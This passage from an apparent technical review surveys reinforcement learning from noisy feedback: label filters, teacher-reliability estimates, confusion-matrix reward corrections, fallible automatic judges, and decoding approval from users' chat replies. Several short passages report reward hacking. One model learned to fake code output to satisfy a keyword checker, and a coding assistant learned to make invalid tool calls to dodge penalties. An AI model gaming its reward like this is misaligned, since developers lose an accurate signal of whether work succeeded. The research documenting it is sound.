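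If this happens nine times out of ten, a classifier trained on these labels will give "safe" a probability of about 0.9 near the hob. Each false "safe" then has a loss of 0.11, while the one correct "unsafe" has a loss of 2.30. The filter therefore keeps the nine false labels and may reverse the correct one. If the recogniser makes the mistake every time, the labels contain no evidence of the error.

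Clean examples can help if some of them show the robot reaching over the hob, because the classifier then starts with the right prediction. But if a batch contains more errors than the filter is set to remove, some of them get through. The classifier then learns from those errors, and its predictions may gradually come to match the recogniser's output.

REPaIR could catch this mistake if touching the hob ended the task with a large penalty. No episode that included the move would then have a high total reward, so REPaIR would not trust the label "safe". It could not catch the mistake if touching the hob had no effect on the task's reward. Detecting a repeated error therefore requires evidence from outside the labels, such as a task reward or clean examples of the same situation.

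Two of the CANDERE-COACH researchers later tested patterned errors directly. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn a reward model from comparisons, where a teacher says which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. They used RIME, a filter that also looks for labels that conflict with its model's predictions. The table gives the final scores of two simulated walking and running robots, averaged over five runs, when 40% of the comparisons were wrong:

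| Where the errors fell | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 120 | 309 |
| On pairs of similar movements | 360 | 270 |
| On pairs that the reward model scored about equally | 113 | 2 |
| On pairs chosen by both criteria | 170 | 0 |

Errors in comparing two similar movements can do little harm, because choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Errors are harder to filter out where the reward model's predictions are uncertain, because they don't contradict a confident prediction. In HalfCheetah, these errors almost entirely stopped the robot from learning.

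The paper also reports that RIME often failed to beat three methods that had no filter. RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of cases in HalfCheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in a task with a four-legged robot. But if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure counts against the filter.

The same researchers then replaced the scripted teacher with AI models that judged pictures. In Cart Pole, the smallest model was wrong in 45.8% of its comparisons, but the agent scored −201, far better than the −2,237 it scored with random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes involved pictures that looked almost the same. A recogniser that mishears "unsafe" may be much more harmful, because its mistakes happen when the person is trying to warn the robot.

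### Learning one reliability score per teacher

Instead of judging each label, an agent can estimate how reliable each teacher is. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise in this way. For each action, the agent calculates:

C = (P × number of "good" labels + (1 − P) × number of "bad" labels) / total number of labels

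P is the probability that an action is right, based on both task experience and feedback. C is the estimated share of a teacher's labels that are correct. If an action has three "good" labels and one "bad", and P is 0.9, then C is (2.7 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.70. If P is only 0.1, C is 0.30. The agent uses the new C to update P, repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, and combines the results across actions into one C per teacher.

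In a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers, the agent's estimates of each teacher's C approached the true values, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent learned faster than one that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone. A teacher who was right 20% of the time was as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to reverse the less accurate teacher's labels.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends this method by tracking how uncertain each estimate of C is. In Pac-Man, the agent did well with simulated teachers whose true reliability was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. An agent that always assumed 0.8 did best of all when that was correct, but poorly otherwise. Estimating reliability is therefore a good substitute for knowing it, although it doesn't work as well.

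The 2025 agent also asked for feedback on the actions it was least sure about. In a simulation of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, it kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in the target range 88.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% without feedback. An agent that asked about random actions reached 80.4%, so most of the gain came from having feedback at all. The researchers did not compare estimated and fixed reliability in this task.

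A single score per teacher can hide differences between a recogniser's error rates. In the earlier example, a recogniser misread 60% of one person's "bad"s as "good" but only 2% of their "good"s as "bad". If the person uses both words equally often, C is 0.69. But a reported "bad" is right 95% of the time and a reported "good" only 62%, so an agent that uses 0.69 for both trusts criticism too little and praise too much. A confusion matrix would record the two error rates separately. Yamagata and colleagues also suggested estimating C separately for different groups of states, which could reveal a teacher who is unreliable only in certain situations.

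TriTrust-PBRL, a method by Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gives each teacher a trust value α that can be positive, near zero or negative. It learns these values together with a reward model R from comparisons between two behaviours:

P(teacher prefers behaviour 1) = σ(α × [R(1) − R(2)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If α is near zero, the teacher's choices are close to random, and if it is negative, the agent reverses them. But changing the sign of every α and of the whole reward model gives the same probabilities, so the agent can't tell from the labels alone whether most teachers are right or most are wrong. The method therefore assumes that reliable teachers outnumber those who give reversed answers. In simulations that met this condition, it found the correct sign about 99% of the time.

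That assumption is risky when the same recogniser processes everyone's speech. If it reverses the same word for most users, their labels will agree with one another, and the agent may distrust the few people whose words are recognised correctly. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* groups users who give similar "good" and "bad" labels, so that their combined feedback dilutes individual errors. This worked in simulations with several kinds of injected error. With real speech, the method could group people whose accents the recogniser misrecognises in the same way and treat the shared mistake as their preference.

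Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, describe an agent that monitors its own learning for signs of trouble. It tracks how much its policy and its uncertainty fluctuate, slowly adjusts a trust weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies each update by that weight. When the researchers corrupted the task's rewards in simulation, the trust weight fell, and it recovered gradually after they restored the correct rewards. They don't claim that these internal signs are always enough. A recogniser that makes the same mistake every time might produce steady learning and so keep the trust weight high.

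The studies that estimated a teacher's reliability used simulated teachers or corrupted rewards, and none used a speech, gesture or brain-signal recogniser. Kim and colleagues used real brain recordings, but with fixed weights. In the wider field, fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors, according to a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*.

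## Correcting rewards when the error rates are known

A designer who has measured how often a recogniser misclassifies praise and criticism can correct for its errors by changing the reward each label brings, without discarding any labels. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, showed how to choose the new values, which they call surrogate rewards, so that the errors cancel out on average. The correction makes individual rewards vary more, and it can do harm if the measured error rates are wrong.

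### Two equations for two words

Suppose praise should be worth +1 and criticism −1, but the recogniser reports 20% of praise as criticism and 10% of criticism as praise. At face value, praise then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and criticism 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. To restore the intended averages, let x be the reward for a heard "good" and y the reward for a heard "bad":

0.8x + 0.2y = +1

0.1x + 0.9y = −1

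The solution is x = +1.57 and y = −1.29. Praise now averages 0.8 × 1.57 − 0.2 × 1.29 = +1, and criticism averages 0.1 × 1.57 − 0.9 × 1.29 = −1.

A larger vocabulary adds one equation for each signal. Wang and colleagues write the general solution as:

surrogate rewards = C⁻¹ × intended rewards

Here C is the confusion matrix and C⁻¹ is its inverse. They proved that Q-learning with these rewards still converges to the optimal values, as long as C has an inverse and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

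The inverse is useful when rewards are unequal, as they are for the voice-taught Pioneer robot. If its recogniser misrecognised 20% of "bad"s (−10) as "excellent" (+50) and made no other errors, a spoken "bad" would give an average reward of +2. Counting each recognised "bad" as −25 would bring the average back to −10, since 0.8 × (−25) + 0.2 × 50 = −10.

With only two labels, the correction multiplies every reward by one constant and adds another (1.43 and 0.14 in the first example). If people's feedback is the only reward and each choice is a separate decision, this leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. The correction matters when the agent adds feedback to a task reward. In the earlier vase example, where the recogniser swapped 20% of the words, counting each word as ±16.7 instead of ±10 would restore the intended averages, and the robot would avoid the vase again. When the recogniser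 misrecognises criticism more often than praise, the correction also removes the reward the agent could gain by pacing.

### The price in variance

The surrogate rewards are further apart than +1 and −1, so each remaining error moves the agent further in the wrong direction. If e₊ is the share of praise misheard as criticism and e₋ the share of criticism misheard as praise, the gap between the two rewards is 2/D, where:

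D = 1 − e₊ − e₋

This table shows what happens as the two rates approach a sum of 1. The last column gives roughly how many times the person must praise an action before the standard error of its average reward falls to 0.5:

| Praise misheard | Criticism misheard | Heard "good" | Heard "bad" | Remarks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | +1.57 | −1.29 | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | +2.5 | −2.5 | 21 |
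| 40% | 40% | +5 | −5 | 96 |
| 45% | 45% | +10 | −10 | 396 |
| 50% | 50% | undefined | undefined | no number is enough |

Wang and colleagues proved that the experience needed grows by at most a factor proportional to 1/D². They also suggested blending the surrogate reward with the uncorrected one, which adds some bias but makes the rewards steadier.

In their experiments, the correction helped most when errors were common. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the agent earns +1 for each step, up to 200, and the researchers changed some of these rewards to −1. If more than half are changed, the average reward per step is negative, so the agent does better by letting the pole fall. At a noise level of 0.7, Q-learning scored 57 with uncorrected rewards and 178 with surrogate rewards. On five Atari games at a noise level of 0.3, surrogate rewards raised scores by 120% on average.

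Agents that did not know the matrix could estimate it. For each action in each state, they treated the most common label as the true one and counted how often the other labels appeared. With this estimated matrix, Q-learning scored 172 in CartPole, and the average gain on the Atari games was 81%. In Seaquest, one of the Atari games, the score was lower with the estimated correction (262) than with no correction (409).

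A majority vote would be risky with speech because a recogniser that misheard most of a person's "bad"s as "good" would make the false labels look correct, as with the filter in CANDERE-COACH. The method also requires the true reward for an action to stay the same, but with human feedback it often changes.

### Unrecognised remarks carry information

The same equations work when the recogniser sometimes returns no label. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) similarly treats missing labels in ordinary supervised learning as a special case of label noise. Suppose the recogniser has these rates:

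| The person | Heard correctly | Unrecognised | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| praises | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| criticises | 80% | 10% | 10% |

If unrecognised remarks count as zero, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 for praise and 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 for criticism. Counting remarks heard as praise as +1.91 and remarks heard as criticism as −1.49 restores the average rewards to +1 and −1, with unrecognised remarks still counted as zero.

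Giving unrecognised remarks a nonzero reward works better than counting them as zero because it can reduce the variance. The recogniser leaves praise unrecognised three times as often as criticism, so if the person uses both equally often, an unrecognised remark has a 75% chance of being praise. The designer can now choose three rewards but has to restore only two averages, which leaves room to reduce the variance. Counting an unrecognised remark as +1, heard praise as +1.43 and heard criticism as −1.55 keeps the average reward at +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and lowers the variance, averaged over the two, from 1.28 to 1.00.

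Policy shaping can use the matrix more directly. By Bayes' rule, heard praise multiplies the odds that the person approves by 6 (0.6 / 0.1), an unrecognised remark multiplies them by 3, and heard criticism divides them by 8. So if an action starts at even odds and gets two unrecognised remarks, there is a 90% chance that the person approves of it.

If the interface does not distinguish unrecognised speech from silence, a reward of +1 for "no label" would also reward every silent step. The matrix then needs a row for silence, which also lets the correction account for phantom input. With the made-up matrix from the start of the report, the three-way correction gives +1.21 for "good", −1.60 for "bad" and −0.02 for no label, a penalty that cancels the phantom praise.

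The method works with graded feedback, such as the table-balancing robot's sentiment scores, if the designer divides the scale into intervals and treats each interval as a label. Narrower intervals preserve more detail but require measuring more error rates. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to rewards that remain continuous after errors alter them.

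### A computer-use agent with a fallible judge

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the correction to an agent that tries to follow written instructions on a computer by clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging. After each attempt, a second AI model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had succeeded. This verdict was the agent's only reward.

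To measure the judge's errors, the researchers compared its verdicts with correct labels on tasks that they kept out of training. They used 20 tasks for each of 42 applications on each operating system. If e₋ is the share of failures that the judge accepts and e₊ the share of successes that it rejects, the corrected reward is:

(verdict − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

The verdict is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Their Linux results imply that the judge rejected about 52% of successes and accepted about 25% of failures, so D was only 0.23. After correction, a "success" verdict counts as +3.30 and a "failure" verdict as −1.12.

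The researchers trained either one model for all three operating systems or a separate model for each. The table shows how often the agents completed tasks in standard tests:

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Shared model, uncorrected verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Shared model, corrected verdicts | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, uncorrected verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
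| Separate models, corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

With separate models, the correction added 5.1 percentage points on average, and the corrected agents beat the untrained one by 12.6 points. With a shared model, the correction added only 1.6 points.

These gains may not have come from removing bias. Each separate model's only reward was one verdict per task, so the correction just rescaled and shifted that reward. Sumyk and Kosovan note that this makes no difference on average to the kind of algorithm they used, although it can affect the stability of training. Larger rewards may simply have made the agent learn in bigger steps. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar correction from another research group as "effectively a change in learning rate".

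In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found that some algorithms cancel the correction completely. In GRPO, a language model writes several answers to a question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread. This removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so the researchers also replaced the measured spread with an estimate of what it would be without errors. They trained a small model on school maths problems using two automatic judges. When they made both corrections, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one judge and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. When they corrected only the rewards, accuracy fell to 72.8% with the first judge and rose only to 73.1% with the second.

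### When noisy rewards stop improving a model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied how inaccurate an automatic checker can be before training stops working. They trained a language model to write Python programs and randomly reversed some of the results of the programs' tests. The model solved about 12.8% of problems on its first attempt before training. These are the averages of five runs after training:

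| Failures accepted | Successes rejected | D | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

When D is 0, the model can learn nothing from the rewards. When D is below 0, wrong programs earn more on average than correct ones, and the model learns to write them. At the same value of D, accepting wrong programs did somewhat more damage than rejecting correct ones.

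Rad and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that errors slow learning but do not change the final result if D is above 0. Their training runs were too short to test this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the accuracy gap persisted with much more computation. One possible reason is that many training methods penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. With such a penalty, the mathematical models of Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both predict that errors also lower the final accuracy, because the weakened reward no longer outweighs the penalty.

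D is also a poor guide when the agent can cause the errors. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". One model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives that model's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly" instead, the model still reached 64.3%.

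A robot could similarly learn to cause errors in its recogniser. Suppose the designer measures error rates of 20% and 10% in a quiet room and sets the rewards to +1.57 for praise and −1.29 for criticism. If one action is so noisy that the recogniser misclassifies 60% of the criticism as praise, that action earns an average of 0.6 × 1.57 − 0.4 × 1.29 = +0.43 when the person criticises it. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested reward corrections against errors that the agent can learn to exploit.

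### What carries over from machine judges to human feedback

These 2026 experiments used automated feedback during training, with no human praise or criticism. An AI model judged the computer-use agent, while Rad and colleagues used program tests and altered the results.

The algebra carries over because it depends only on the error rates. The limit at D = 0 also carries over when two-label feedback is the agent's only reward. An agent that also has a task reward may still learn at that limit, unless the random feedback outweighs the task reward, as in Najar and colleagues' maze.

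The size of the gains does not carry over to a robot taught by a person, who may give it a hundred verdicts, whereas these agents received thousands. The extra variance matters much more with so few. The judges also always returned a verdict, so the experiments did not test unrecognised or phantom input. Correcting a judge's errors brings the reward closer to whether the task succeeded, but correcting a speech recogniser's errors only recovers what the person said, including any mistaken praise.

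### Measuring the matrix for one speaker

A recogniser is easier to calibrate than a judge in one respect, because the designer can tell the person what to say and so knows the right label. A calibration session could work like this:

1. The person says each feedback word many times, in random order, at the distances they will use during training.
2. The robot moves as it would during the task, so that its motors make their usual noise.
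3. The person also stays silent for some periods, to reveal phantom input.
4. The designer counts how often each word, and silence, produces each label. Each row of counts, divided by its total, becomes a row of the matrix.

If the true error rates are 20% and 10%, saying each word 50 times would give an estimate of D with a standard error of about 0.07, or 10% of its value. But El Mansouri and colleagues' formula requires about 450 examples of each word to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the estimate is within 20% of the true value.

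Rare errors are especially hard to measure. If the recogniser makes no mistakes in 20 attempts at "bad", the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. That is close to the rate at which criticism becomes a net reward for the Pioneer, which is one "bad" in six mistaken for "excellent". People may also say "bad" differently when reading from a list than when a robot has just dropped a cup, so recordings from real training sessions are a useful check.

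### When the matrix is wrong or drifts

Small errors in the matrix usually do little harm. *Robust Deep Ordinal Regression Under Label Noise* (2019) used a similar correction in supervised learning and found that it worked well with approximate error rates. Errors are most dangerous when D is close to 0. If the true error rates are both 40% and the designer tests each word only 20 times, there is about a 7% chance that the estimate of D will be negative, which would make the correction reverse every label.

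Correcting one person's feedback with another person's error-rate matrix can be worse than not correcting it. Suppose the designer sets the rewards to +1.57 and −1.29 for one speaker, but the next speaker's accent makes the recogniser mishear 10% of their praise as criticism and 40% of their criticism as praise. The robot then receives an average of +1.29 for praise and −0.14 for criticism, so it gains 1.14 each time it takes one praised step forward and one criticised step back. With uncorrected rewards of +1 and −1, it would gain 0.60, or nothing if recognition were perfect.

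Error rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker language models but only 17% from stronger ones. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that their judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new situations. They suggest measuring the rates separately for each kind of task, limiting the size of corrected rewards and ignoring verdicts when the judge's confidence is low. For a robot, the designer could measure one matrix with the motors running and another with them off.

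Another option is to keep updating the estimated error rate during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that does this by sending about 10% of a checker's rejections to a second checker. A robot could similarly ask the person to confirm one remark in ten by pressing a button. If the person made 200 remarks in a session, this would give only 20 checks, enough to reveal a failing microphone but not a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%.

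## Language models that read approval and complaint in users' replies

People often give feedback without using an agreed word like "good" or "bad". Someone who says "no, the other one" is complaining, and someone who moves straight on to the next request is probably satisfied. The table-balancing robot accepted any phrase but scored its sentiment without considering what had just happened. A language model can interpret the reply in context. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, used this to train a model on its own past conversations with people.

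### A game where the next remark is the feedback

The model and a person are shown the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. Only the person knows which three to five are targets. The person describes the targets in typed messages, and the model can only select or deselect shapes. They win if the model has selected every target and nothing else before their turns run out.

The player was IDEFICS2-8B, a language model that also accepts images. The researchers first trained it on 90 turns from games between people. After each round of games, the original version of IDEFICS2-8B acted as the recogniser, or "decoder", and labelled each of the player's actions according to what the person wrote next. The researchers then retrained the player on the labelled actions from every round so far.

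The decoder classified the person's last message as positive or negative feedback, with "neutral" as a third option in one version of the prompt. The prompt listed corrections and words such as "no" and "undo" as typical signs of negative feedback, and "yes", "okay" or simply moving on as signs of positive feedback. The two-label version also included a rule to lean towards negative if the message sounded neutral. The decoder output a single word.

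The decoder received only text, so it could not check whether the player had picked the right shape. It only had to classify the person's reaction, which is easier. Three annotators who reviewed the same turns agreed 93% of the time on whether the person was satisfied, but only 65% of the time on which shapes the person had wanted.

### How each label enters training

Chen and colleagues compared three training methods:

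| Method | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | Model learns to repeat the action | Discarded | Discarded |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward of +1 | Reward of 0 | Reward of −0.1 |
| KTO | Example of a desirable action | Discarded | Example of an undesirable action |

The reinforcement learning method updates the policy as COACH does, with the reward in place of the person's feedback, but also multiplies each change by a factor c. A reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged, so counting a neutral reply as zero has the same effect as discarding it. If an algorithm first subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does, a neutral reply can change the policy. With an average of 0.4, for example, it would count as −0.4 and discourage the action.

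The factor c is 1 for positive and neutral labels. For negative labels, it is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the player chose it. If that probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, c is 0.1, so the penalty has a tenth of its original weight. Without this factor, training could keep lowering the probability of an action that the player had almost stopped choosing.

### Six rounds of games

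The researchers tested each training method with two and three labels, collecting about 330 games per version in each round. They ran all six versions for three rounds and continued the best one for three more. In total, people played 7,230 games and wrote 55,004 messages over four weeks. The player won 31.4% of games before this training, and its success rate then changed as follows:

| Training method | Labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
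|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | Two | 55.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | Three | 55.8% | 67.8% | 74.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Two | 50.0% | 64.4% | 70.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Three | 56.8% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| KTO | Two | 45.1% | 52.0% | 46.9% |
| KTO | Three | 50.0% | 61.7% | 66.1% |

The model trained by filtered fine-tuning with two labels won about 77% of its games in rounds 4 and 5, then 81.9% in round 6. People could have caused some of this improvement by learning to write clearer descriptions. To check, the researchers brought back the untrained model in the last round, and it won 33.0% of its games. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from training. Pairs of people won all 50 of their games, so the trained model still had room to improve.

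### Moving on, misread as a complaint

The decoder rarely mistook a complaint for approval. More than 90% of the replies it labelled positive came from people whom the annotators considered satisfied or neutral. Its main error was labelling approval as negative, which happened in roughly 15% of all cases. In one example, the person showed approval by moving on to the next target, and the decoder labelled the message negative even though the prompt listed moving on as a positive sign.

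These errors did little harm to filtered fine-tuning, which ignores negative labels. In round 3, people were satisfied with about 48% of the best player's actions. If the decoder mislabelled 15 of every 100 actions as negative and made no other errors, it would label 33 actions positive, all correctly, and 67 negative, 15 of them (22%) wrongly. Filtered fine-tuning would lose nearly a third of its good examples but would not train on any wrong labels.

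Negative feedback did not help overall. After three rounds, both versions of reinforcement learning did worse than filtered fine-tuning with the same labels. The gap was 8 percentage points with two labels, which is unlikely to be chance in samples of this size, and 3.7 points with three labels, which could be chance. KTO did worse still, and its two-label version began to produce meaningless commands. KTO's results are weaker evidence against negative feedback, because KTO also continued training from the previous round's model while the other methods started afresh.

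Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a complaint rules out one action without showing which one is right. Ten shapes allow 1,024 selections, so ruling out one gives the player little guidance. The false complaints may also have contributed.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

A neutral label can mean that the person expressed no judgement, or that the decoder could not determine the person's judgement. "Is there a time limit?" contains no opinion about the last action, while "The one on the left" may be a correction or a description of the next target. Chen and colleagues' decoder gives both cases the same label. When the only labels are positive and negative, the tie-breaking rule pushes both cases towards negative. The researchers also tried asking the model for a numerical score, which might have shown its uncertainty, but the scores were poorly calibrated.

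Combining the two meanings does this system little harm, because neutral labels never change the policy. However, the three-label decoder classified more of the satisfied replies as neutral, so the player had fewer examples to learn from. The researchers concluded that more data was worth a little extra noise, although the difference between the two versions of filtered fine-tuning in round 3 could also be due to chance.

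The distinction matters more when a system reuses neutral replies. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) labelled replies from WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. Their decoder marked a reply as "neutral ambiguity" whenever it lacked strong evidence. They then changed some of these labels to positive if the message closely resembled one with positive feedback within two turns. This added about 12,310 positive examples, and 18 of the 20 they checked supported the rule. But a complaint that the decoder had marked neutral could be relabelled as positive in the same way as a message that expressed no opinion.

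Reading a reply several times could help to distinguish one that contains no judgement from one that is unclear. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks a judge model several times whether a user's reply deserves +1, 0 or −1, and uses the majority vote as the reward. Five votes of 0 would suggest that the reply contains no judgement, while two votes each for +1 and −1 would suggest that it is unclear. Keeping only the majority vote discards this information.

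Discarding doubtful cases can also give a system a way to avoid penalties. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a coding assistant that learns from its users' responses. In a live comparison, training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The company originally discarded examples in which the assistant made an invalid call to a tool, such as a file reader. The assistant learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Similarly, if unclear replies never led to a penalty, a robot could learn to mumble its questions or move noisily.

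### Feedback in ordinary chats

In the shape game, almost every message concerns the last action or the next target. Ordinary conversations are harder to label, and researchers disagree on how much feedback they contain. In WildChat, Peng and colleagues' decoder detected explicit feedback in 18% of follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classified about 38% of follow-ups as praise or as new attempts containing feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages labelled by hand. It counted rephrasing a request as negative feedback, which probably explains part of the difference.

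Liu and colleagues also measured how well GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, could classify feedback in whole conversations. It chose correctly between positive, negative and no feedback only 55.4% of the time. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it identified as feedback contained none. These false detections are a form of phantom input.

They then used KTO to train two models to favour answers that had received praise and avoid those that had received complaints. On WildBench, a test made from difficult user requests, the results were mixed:

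| Source of feedback | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, a site for comparing chatbots | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| WildChat | 24.3 | 11.7 |

Liu and colleagues did not train on error-free labels, so the table cannot show how much of the damage came from decoding errors. Some of the damage may have come from what users chose to praise.

Using the content of a complaint also had mixed effects. A stronger model rewrote WildChat answers to address users' complaints, and Vicuna was trained on the new answers. It scored 6.86 on a set of short questions, compared with 6.38 when trained on answers written without the complaints. On WildBench, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them.

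Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such tests underestimate feedback because the AI judges miss real corrections. They asked models to revise, with and without the user's feedback, answers from real conversations. A large model solved the user's problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model solved it in 53% and 26%. When only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, a judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

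These results make judge bias a plausible explanation for some of the disappointing scores, but they do not show that training on the feedback would work. The researchers measured single revisions, and checked each revision against the feedback itself to decide whether it solved the problem. On real conversations, human annotators agreed only weakly with these decisions (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

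Filtering out low-quality examples can greatly improve the results of training on users' replies. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers using people's follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. Without filtering, its scores rose by only 2.5 points on users' own requests and 3.3 on standard tests. With filtering, which removed examples such as rewrites that a reward model scored below the original answer, they rose by 23.4 and 17.7 points. The filter also removed poor prompts, so the gap does not measure the harm from misread feedback alone. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, Meta's model, while keeping the users' messages, so some complaints may have referred to faults that the new answers did not have.

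Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labels altogether. Their model calculates the probability of each word in its answer twice, once normally and once with the user's next message included in the prompt. The training signal for that word is:

ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

If a user asks for only "yes" or "no" and then complains about an added explanation, the probability of a word in that explanation might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The signal is −1.61, so training makes the word less likely. An unrelated reply usually changes the probabilities very little, so it has almost no effect, although the researchers sometimes saw a change of topic act as weak praise.

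Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 with conversations selected for feedback, but only to 50.7 with a random selection. On hard maths and coding questions, the selected conversations raised its score from 14.0 to 15.5, while the random ones lowered it to 13.4. This method reduces the effect of irrelevant replies, but if the model confidently misunderstands a complaint, training can still change it substantially in the wrong direction.

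### Correctly decoded replies that teach the wrong thing

Even when a decoder interprets a reply correctly, the resulting training signal can be misleading. Peng and colleagues found that users sometimes complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. They corrected about 572 such labels, 0.3% of a dataset of 186,000 examples, then trained a reward model to predict how satisfied users would be. The corrections raised the model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on test questions where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests where the model should have preferred a helpful answer. They therefore reduced the bias against refusals but made the model too favourable to them.

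Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a chatbot for following harmful instructions. In the shape game, the player sometimes selected a shape that didn't match the description but happened to be another target. The person might then accept it and move on, so labelling their reply "positive" would be correct but would teach the player to misunderstand the description.

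Some feedback applies to one person but not to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. An AI model classified only 47.9% of the feedback they extracted as applicable to all users who asked the same question. An agent that serves one person could learn from the rest, but a shared model would need each preference to be linked to the user who expressed it.

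People also contradict themselves. In the user study for *QuickLAP* (2025), which combines spoken or written language with physical corrections, one person told a robot to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly moving the robot closer to it. An agent with only one of these signals could not have noticed the conflict. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes treating a user's correction as a hypothesis until observations support or contradict it. This can catch a false claim about where an object is, but it cannot settle questions about what the user prefers.

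### What better language understanding leaves unsolved

Language models remove the need for a fixed vocabulary with a fixed score for each word. The voice-taught Pioneer gave "excellent" +50 whenever it recognised the word, but a language model can tell that "excellent, except that's the wrong cup" is a complaint. Language models can also interpret replies better than older shortcuts. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested signals such as the length of the user's next message, but noted that a long reply could be a tirade, and its sentiment classifiers struggled with very short messages.

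Sarcasm remains difficult because the words alone may not reveal it. "Oh, great" after a robot drops a cup is probably a complaint, but a decoder that receives only the text has no information about the tone or the dropped cup. It can also be unclear which answer the feedback refers to. Liu and colleagues assumed that it concerned the latest one, but acknowledged that users may be asking for a change to an earlier one. A few messages contained both praise and a request for a correction, and a single label cannot record both.

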